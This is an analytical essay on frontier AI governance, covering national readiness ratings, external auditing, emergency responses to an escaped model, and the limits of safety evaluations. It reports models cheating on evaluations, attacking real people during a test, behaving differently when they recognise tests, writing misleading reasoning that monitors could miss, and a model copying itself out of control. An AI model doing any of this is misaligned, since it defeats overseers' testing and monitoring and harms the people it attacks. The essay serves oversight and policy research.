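The Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report, published by the World Internet Conference in November 2026, covers 24 countries, including some beyond the leading AI powers. It rates them on 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers answered yes-or-no questions under each indicator, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute or has suspended an AI product since the start of 2024. Fixed rules then converted the answers into one of five grades. A country in either of the top two grades has what the report calls "relatively stable arrangements".

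Countries did best on laws, coordinating bodies and similar institutions, where 51% of the ratings were in the top two grades. The share was 34% for technical safety and evaluation, and 27% for rules on who is responsible for agents, open models and supply chains. Individual indicators vary more widely.

| Arrangement | Countries in the top two grades, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating AI standards | 16 |
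| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Organisation, resources and capacity to carry out policy | 7 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

The pattern fits the countries discussed above, which have found it easier to write a standard or set up a committee than to test a model or stop one. One reason, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest, is that red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, depends on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. Fewer than 40% of the countries reached the top two grades for red teaming.

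Even a high grade is weak evidence that a country could judge a frontier model. The resources indicator measures whether a government has dedicated funding for AI governance, but not how much, so $10 million counts the same as $80 million. A country can reach the second-highest grade without any such funding if it has a permanent governance body, binding rules for the government's own use of AI and a training programme for civil servants. For red teaming, published test results count whether they come from a country's companies or from public bodies, so a country could score well without employing any government testers.

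Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to separate rules on paper from practice. Their indicators about implementation require a record of something that happened, such as an enforcement decision or an emergency exercise, rather than just the adoption of a rule. But a record that an exercise took place doesn't show that it went well. Low grades are also uncertain, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. A secretive government may therefore look less prepared than it is. Such a search would largely miss arrangements like the unpublished American framework.

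The totals can also mislead. The table counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can add three countries to a row. Ethiopia counts as much as the United States, although a failure to test models in the United States would matter far more to other countries. The study warns against reading the results as a ranking or applying them to countries outside the sample.

Zeng Yi, of the Beijing safety institute mentioned above, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, co-led the report. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which develop AI themselves. The published grading rules make it easier to check for bias, since a reader who doubts a grade can look for the evidence the rules require.

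### Can outside auditors fill the gap?

Governments need fewer testers of their own if they can rely on private ones. These can be auditors, who check a company's systems and procedures from outside, or embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Organizations available for this work include METR and Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory. Some academics do it too, including Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies.

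The White House accord relies on auditors that the companies hire. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, beginning with a company's own monitoring of its models and an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, followed by outside auditors. A company that hires its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but in the United States a public board sets auditing standards for listed companies and inspects the auditors' work, and AI auditing has no equivalent board.

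There is also no agreed standard for judging a frontier model. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that under the accord, auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That would cover an agent that broke into a government website against its developer's wishes, but it might not cover a model that is dangerous even when it works as intended, such as one built to be very good at hacking. Two auditors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because the accord's wording doesn't specify how often a system may depart from its designers' intentions and still pass.

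In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators much more than the accord requires. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Chiodo calls the proposal "extremely naive". He thinks auditors who receive a million documents may learn as little as those who receive none, and that they mainly need access to people. He also expects evaluators who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of technology law, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural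 capture".

The two objections conflict, because evaluators can't question employees freely without getting to know them. Some closeness is probably worth the risk, since several of the most important facts about a frontier developer, such as how much of its research AI now does, are in internal records that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. Companies could limit the risk by rotating evaluators between firms, and a government or an independent fund could pay the evaluators. A right to redact is harder to make safe, because outsiders can't tell whether a deleted paragraph contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR's study of Anthropic, described earlier, had this problem.

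All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI promote independent evaluation, but the Associated Press notes that both can limit evaluators' access or choose not to use them at all. Several of the bills in Congress would remove that option.

### Are there enough auditors for the December deadline?

The six companies have to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They can probably meet that deadline, because they only have to sign a contract by then, not complete an audit. Because there is no standard for the work, almost any technically competent firm could claim to be qualified.

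Doing the work well would take much longer. METR needed four researchers for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. An equally thorough study at each of the six companies would take 264 researcher-weeks, or about five years of one person's work. Finding enough researchers is possible, but an auditor that started on 31 December would need until mid-March to complete 11 weeks of work, and the companies aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January. Unless a company hired its auditor early, its first review will therefore rest on at most about a month of outside auditing.

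A full audit of a frontier developer would need a larger team than METR's. Chiodo says an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit work that none of its members understand. Developers want to hire the same specialists. Krywko lists the shortage of qualified people as a separate problem from the lack of a standard. Money alone may not solve the shortage quickly, since training a specialist takes years.

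Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluation teams and also hire outsiders. Officials could check the auditors by repeating a sample of their tests and removing firms that missed serious problems. They can also test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, such as how a particular weapon works, which most private auditors are not allowed to see. CAISI would need more than five or six people per company to do either job properly.

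## What would governments do in an AI emergency?

Suppose an AI company's newest, unreleased model turns up on computers rented from a cloud provider, a company that hires out computing power over the internet. The developer didn't rent the computers and can't log in to them. Nobody knows whether a thief copied the model's weights, an employee moved them or the model copied itself. Mengesha and colleagues, who imagined the similar case mentioned earlier, also ask which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. The table gives the most likely answers for the United States and the United Kingdom under existing laws and plans, which were written for other emergencies.

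| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who would notice? | The developer or the cloud provider | The same |
| Who would lead? | Unclear; the FBI, Homeland Security and the president's AI task force all have a claim | Unclear; the Cabinet Office would probably coordinate several bodies |
| What legal power could they use? | A search warrant, if there is evidence of a crime | A search warrant, or emergency regulations if the danger is grave enough |
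| Who would switch off the computers? | The cloud provider's staff | The same |
| How long do emergency powers last? | A year, which the president can keep renewing | 30 days, renewable; Parliament must approve within 7 |

### The first signs

If a model escaped, the developer might notice a large, unexplained transfer of data out of its network. The cloud provider might notice a new customer running many expensive chips around the clock, but plenty of honest customers do that. Neither sign would prove an escape.

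Earlier signs could come from the model's behaviour inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes seven indicators to watch. One is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to do what its developer wants. The institute's *Q&A* about the paper predicts that control will be lost gradually and then suddenly, which would make it hard to say what day the emergency began.

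Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed ways for the US government to detect such signs itself, including regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and resident inspectors like those in nuclear plants. When they wrote this in July 2024, an executive order by President Joe Biden still required developers to share certain safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

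If the developer reported the missing model promptly, officials might have to decide whether to respond before anyone had been harmed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) think they should. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control triggers a response at once, even if nobody has been hurt. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

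Gomez and colleagues give three grounds for acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. The first and third clearly apply to a missing model. The second depends on what the model can do, which officials may know very little about.

They tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five met the bar for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. An incident involving a misaligned autonomous agent led only to an alert, although loss of developer control is one of the automatic triggers. So even a rule meant to catch these cases early depends on how people classify the incident. The test was also small, and the designers chose the cases themselves.

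### Who would take charge?

The closest thing the United States has to a plan for an AI emergency is its plan for cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, put the FBI in charge of pursuing whoever was behind a major cyber incident and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims protect their systems. This division of work makes sense if a spy steals an AI model, but if the model copies itself, the FBI has no attacker to pursue, and the developer is both the victim and the source of the problem.

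Since October 2026 the president has also had a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover "model control and accountability". The force may eventually settle who leads in an emergency, but for now an official who needed to know would have to ask the White House.

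In Britain, one department normally leads the emergency response, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms, known as COBR, when a crisis involves several departments. The National Cyber Security Centre would handle the technical side of a cyberattack and the National Crime Agency could investigate any crime, while the AI Security Institute knows the most about frontier models. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost very little.

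Wasil and colleagues set out what the US government should do in the first 48 hours after detecting a dangerous acceleration in AI research. It should halt work on the model, secure the weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. If the model is already missing, it's too late to secure the weights. Wasil and colleagues accept that a government has few options once weights have spread, and would put most of the effort into preventing theft.

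RAND, a US policy research organisation, has done much of the other planning work. According to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), RAND's October 2025 paper *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* argued that governments urgently needed plans, and outlined the institutions and rules they should set up first. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework that, in Gruetzemacher's summary, emphasises organisations' readiness and the coordination between them. The paper also recommends better protection of model weights and stronger safety cultures.

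Drills are an inexpensive way to find out whether a plan works. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Such an exercise tests senior officials' decisions, but it wouldn't show whether a cloud provider's duty officer would believe a 3 a.m. phone call from the government, so companies need to take part in drills as well.

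### Which laws could switch the model off?

The quickest way to stop the model is for an official to ask the cloud provider running it to suspend the customer's account. This needs no special law, because a provider's contract normally lets it suspend a customer who breaks its terms. The official must know which account to suspend, and the provider must be willing to do it. This approach works less well if the model is running at a dozen small providers, or if a provider worries that a customer it cuts off by mistake will sue.

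If a US provider refused, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the machines. In April 2021, a judge went further and let the FBI remotely delete malicious software from hundreds of privately owned computers without asking their owners. But human hackers had installed that software. A thief who took the model's weights would also have committed a crime, since stealing trade secrets is a federal offence. If the model had copied itself and paid for the computers with money it had earned honestly, prosecutors might struggle to say who had committed which crime.

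Older American emergency laws are poorly suited to an AI emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions only to deal with a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and only where there is a foreign interest in the property. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wired communication networks after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A court would have to read either law very broadly for it to cover an American company's model on American computers. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, described earlier, would create more suitable powers, but Congress hasn't passed them.

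The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported in September 2025 that the UK government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Gevao, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The centre wants an AI bill that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to a model during an emergency. It also wants companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

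The centre's conclusion is slightly too strong if taken literally. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that ban activities and confiscate or destroy property, which could presumably include servers. But the emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare, and existing laws must be too slow or too weak to deal with it. Ministers didn't use these powers even for COVID-19. The Act does cover emergencies that are about to happen, but it would be hard to show that a model on a rented server was about to cause one if it had done nothing harmful so far, and the model might have moved by the time there was enough evidence.

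### What would break

Suspending a model that is on one account affects almost nobody else. But if the model has spread through a data centre and nobody can tell which machines it is using, the provider may have to shut down every machine there, including those that handle a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. The second includes cutting off parts of the network and denying the AI computing power. The most severe includes shutting down the electricity supply, where governments would accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He also cites a RAND analysis of global options, which included shutting down the internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics.

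These extreme measures are relevant only if an AI system can keep running despite determined efforts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged in their 2026 safety report that systems at the time couldn't escape human control permanently. If that is still true, an escaped model would probably be a problem for only one or two cloud providers. Governments have reason to plan anyway, because a more capable model would quickly become harder to stop, and looking up the relevant laws would use up the hours when one phone call was still enough to stop it.

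Gruetzemacher recommends different responses depending on whether an AI is trying to resist. For accidental losses of control, such as trading agents reacting to each other faster than people can intervene, he proposes circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market. Engineers could install them now with little political difficulty. If an AI adapts to its opponents' actions, he recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

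A missing model may be hard to categorize at first, because it might be resisting control or following a thief's instructions. In the second case, finding the thief could matter more than switching off the machines running the model, because the thief could otherwise restart it elsewhere.

### Proving that it has gone

Once the model stops running, governments will be under great pressure to restore services. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials relax the restrictions before removing the threat, they will face the same emergency again. A frontier model needs specialised chips to run, so cloud providers know where to look for a running copy. But a dormant copy needs only storage space, and no search could prove that every copy had been found. Someone would have to decide how much doubt to accept before restoring services such as hospital computer systems.

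Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know their country can get through a long interruption with limited harm. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in backup power and in secure supplies of food and medicine. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. These investments would be worthwhile even without an AI emergency, because they would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Gruetzemacher's further suggestion, that resilience would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, is much more speculative.

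Governments would also need to learn from the emergency. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list emergency response and improvement after incidents among the most evident gaps in the 24 countries they assessed.

### Preparing for the wrong emergency

A government is more likely to have a plan for an emergency that is on its official list of risks. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment ranks risks by their likelihood and the damage they would do. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any that assessors expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

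Under the two-year limit, an AI danger that officials expected to arise in 2030 would not enter the assessment until 2028. That leaves little time to prepare, given that the EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

The likelihood floor looks easier to meet. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, which is 100 times the floor. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and experts disagree so widely about AI that the same event could fall above or below the floor depending on whom the assessors asked.

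The UK also classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that wears a country down, rather than an acute risk, which is a distinct event. This fits some harms. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single event marks the start of such a problem, so they suggest that governments monitor its rate and respond to abnormal changes. But a missing model is an acute emergency, and officials who think of AI only as a chronic risk have less reason to prepare for one.

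Even a top-ranked risk can surprise planners. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, like the one that causes COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Some of the work was still useful. Officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, which the government adapted into the Coronavirus Act 2020, and Parliament passed it within a week of its introduction. Planning for the wrong kind of AI incident could still give governments a draft law and an up-to-date list of people to call.

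The UK's National Capabilities Assessment relies less on prediction, because it examines what the government can do in an emergency. The 2026 assessment, led by the Cabinet Office, covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and for the first time used a red team to look for weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only way the UK could currently prepare for acute AI emergencies, but say it lacks AI scenarios, which their pilot tries to supply. Without such scenarios, assessors could find that the government is good at restoring power and distributing food without checking whether anyone knows how to find a model in a data centre.

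Of the 15 scenarios that US federal emergency planners adopted in the mid-2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities the government thought it needed. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report did not include AI risk.

### When the computers are in another country

If the rented computers are abroad but belong to an American company, a call to its headquarters may still be enough. Otherwise the government has to ask another government for help. The Budapest Convention, which the United States and the UK have joined but China hasn't, already provides a quick way to do this for cybercrime by requiring each member to keep a contact point open around the clock. But members cooperate on criminal investigations, so the government asking for help might again have to explain what crime it was investigating.

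China is the hardest case. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. It's unclear how far the two sides have got in deciding who would answer a call and what the caller would have to disclose.

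Even with a well-staffed channel, American officials who told Beijing that a frontier model was running in a Chinese data centre would also be revealing where to find a copy of the weights. They might instead try to deal with the model secretly, which could look like a cyberattack on China. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on what happens to a recovered model, for example that the country that finds it will delete it while experts from both sides watch.

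The international network of government testing institutes could help interpret the evidence, because its members already test models together. But China wasn't a founding member, and the British and American institutes have no power to order anyone to switch off a computer. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still described it as a proposal in November 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list international exercises and exchanges of risk information among the areas where countries are least prepared.

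Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think it will probably take a serious disruption to break the deadlock in global AI governance. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, their study for the London think tank Chatham House, they looked at the results of earlier crises, including the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017. Mengesha and colleagues take the study to show that countries built their response networks during these crises rather than beforehand.

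That is a reason to prepare, because the study also finds that crises more often bring existing mechanisms into use than create new ones. Chatham House therefore recommends drafting agreements, connecting technical experts and opening diplomatic back channels before they are needed. The response to WannaCry was more informal. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the software's code, which turned out to stop it spreading. It would be unwise to count on an equally simple remedy for an AI model. Chatham House also says its review of past crises isn't comprehensive, so it can't establish how often a crisis leads to better governance and how often it just does damage.

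### Acting too early, or for the wrong reasons

First reports are often wrong, as OpenAI's first notice to Australia was about stolen credentials. If officials shut down a data centre over a false alarm, the government itself would harm the hospitals that rely on it. Officials should therefore need stronger evidence for orders that are more disruptive or harder to reverse. Suspending one account for two days may cost an innocent customer some money, which the government could repay. Cutting off a region's network should require much stronger evidence and a decision by someone more senior.

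Leaders could also misuse emergency powers on purpose. A president who could stop any model might use that power to punish a company that had criticised him, or to help its competitor. Wasil and colleagues speculate that, after an emergency, the United States would probably nationalise the development of the most dangerous AI. Nationalisation might keep that AI away from careless companies, but it would also give the government's leaders sole control of an extremely powerful technology. Mengesha and colleagues count concentration of power among the four most severe kinds of AI threat, alongside loss of control.

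Time limits help if they are hard to extend. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and Parliament can end them much sooner. In the United States, Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the vote. The emergency President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025 because every president since had renewed it.

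Refusing to create any new powers would also be risky. In a real crisis, officials without a suitable law would probably stretch an unsuitable one, such as a wartime power over communications, and the courts might not rule until the crisis was over. A new law would be harder to abuse if it named the official in charge, covered only the model in question, expired within weeks and gave the developer a quick hearing. FRONTIER's provisional orders, which would last 45 days, come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

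A developer might still hesitate to call the government if it expected to lose its most valuable model by doing so. Legislators could encourage developers to call by promising that any company that immediately reports a missing model can keep using its own secure copy, unless that copy is also dangerous.

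## Can researchers tell whether a model is dangerous?

Letting a developer keep using its own copy of a missing model makes sense only if someone can tell whether that copy is dangerous. Most of the evidence would come from evaluations, which directly show only what a model did on particular tasks, with particular tools and instructions. To conclude that the model is safe to use, an official has to assume that the testers brought out everything it can do, that their tasks resembled real use, that the model hadn't already seen the answers, and that it would have behaved the same way outside the test.

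### Hidden abilities and cheating

Testers can miss an ability if they don't give the model the right tools. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's working memory. Testers could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

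The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. This brings out more of what a model can do, but it also makes the test riskier. During one such test in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in a UK AISI study tried to cheat on hacking evaluations, for example by searching for solutions online or attacking systems outside the test. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often. The institute thinks training has a large influence on how often a model cheats.

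In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
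| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Its suite had few very long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative ones. That is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work. The longer tasks that METR introduced in November should help, but they won't stop models from cheating.

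METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable judgment, but a method based on the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it.

### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%. ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for an even shorter time. The best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026, less than six months before Astra's results.

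Once models score close to 100% on a test, the test can't distinguish a model that barely masters the tasks from one that could do far harder work. A law that tied its restrictions to ARC-AGI-3 in March would have needed a new test by September, and California took longer than those six months to pass SB 53.

Some benchmarks also contain many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. These were the 27.6% of the set that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

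The faulty problems make up about 16% of the set. An excellent programmer could fail them by writing a correct fix that the checks don't accept, while a model that had memorised an accepted one could pass. Memorisation might therefore raise a model's score, and bad marking might lower it.

### From an exam to a laboratory

Tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon have to use substitutes for the real activity. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what an evaluator ideally wants to know:

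Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Researchers can estimate all three for cyberattacks from incident records and practice networks, but they can observe none of them for biological attacks, because there have been almost no sophisticated ones in modern times. Most tests of biological risk therefore measure knowledge. On one virology troubleshooting test, frontier models score around 52% and human experts around 22%.

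Knowing the answers is only part of laboratory work. In mid-2025, researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, one group with access to AI models and the other with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

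This trial is much better evidence about practical help than an exam score, but it doesn't rule out a large effect. Only about nine people completed the sequence, so the trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit on that measure. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

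The result also applies to models that are more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people plan biological work. Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the pattern could be noise.

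### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a model goes through 10,000 independent trials without doing anything harmful. If the true chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a billion uses |
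| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 3% | Up to 30 million |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | Up to 300,000 |
| 1 million | About 0.0003% | Up to 3,000 |
| 3 billion | About 1 in a billion | About 1 |

Popular models handle so many requests that a failure too rare to appear in ten thousand trials can still occur in use. That many trials may be enough if the failure is a rude answer, but far too few if it is an attack on a hospital's network.

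The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one scenario 10,000 times provides a lot of evidence about that scenario but very little about any other. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed case of any of four frontier models sabotaging safety research. That is encouraging, but UK AISI cautioned that a later round of sabotage tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

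The bound doesn't hold if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 98% of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 200 provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real. If there are no failures in those 200, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, it could pass them all and still fail every time in real use. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, and the testers usually don't know what share the model has recognised.

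A model could also make the calculation wrong without recognising any test. UK AISI points out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of succeeding, which the institute's tests might not catch. A good opportunity might arise only once in a million real uses, so it might never come up in laboratory tests.

### How often do models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 746 transcripts drawn from both. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the other models tested from the same company.

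These scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real conversations came from which AI model had written the replies. They asked models directly whether a transcript was a test, but a model that can answer correctly might never consider the question while working. A model might also answer dishonestly, which they didn't test for.

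In late 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, while the company's three newer models did so in at most 1%. However, Mythos 5 wrote unprompted that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

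In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra tried to deliver an attack in 32% of runs, and it might have done so less often if it had believed the targets were real. The result is still concerning because a model can mistake real targets for simulated ones. In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that the test is a simulation.

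Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one run, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but went ahead with the dangerous task anyway.

That comparison can't establish cause and effect, because the runs that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. An experiment on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, provides stronger evidence. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

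However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly finds that, in openly available models, detecting a test is only weakly linked to acting differently. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't prove that a test result is wrong, but testers have to check whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour before they rely on good behaviour.

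Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions about a model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that wouldn't issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did report results for Astra. But according to Transformer, Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

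### Reading the model's reasoning

Most of what researchers know about evaluation awareness comes from the chain of thought, the text that models write while working through a problem. Developers read this text, often with another AI model's help, because it can reveal what a model plans to do before it acts, and can help them distinguish a mistake from a deliberate breach of the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they couldn't have understood the July incident without the chain of thought.

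This text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting written mentions gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. The written reasoning can also be misleading. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for treating real targets as simulated, and a monitor that accepted those arguments would have found nothing wrong.

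Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not training its models against their chains of thought. In 2025, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

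OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than Sol's. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But according to Transformer, the company acknowledged that it probably wouldn't be able to tell if Astra deliberately hid its abilities in a test. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

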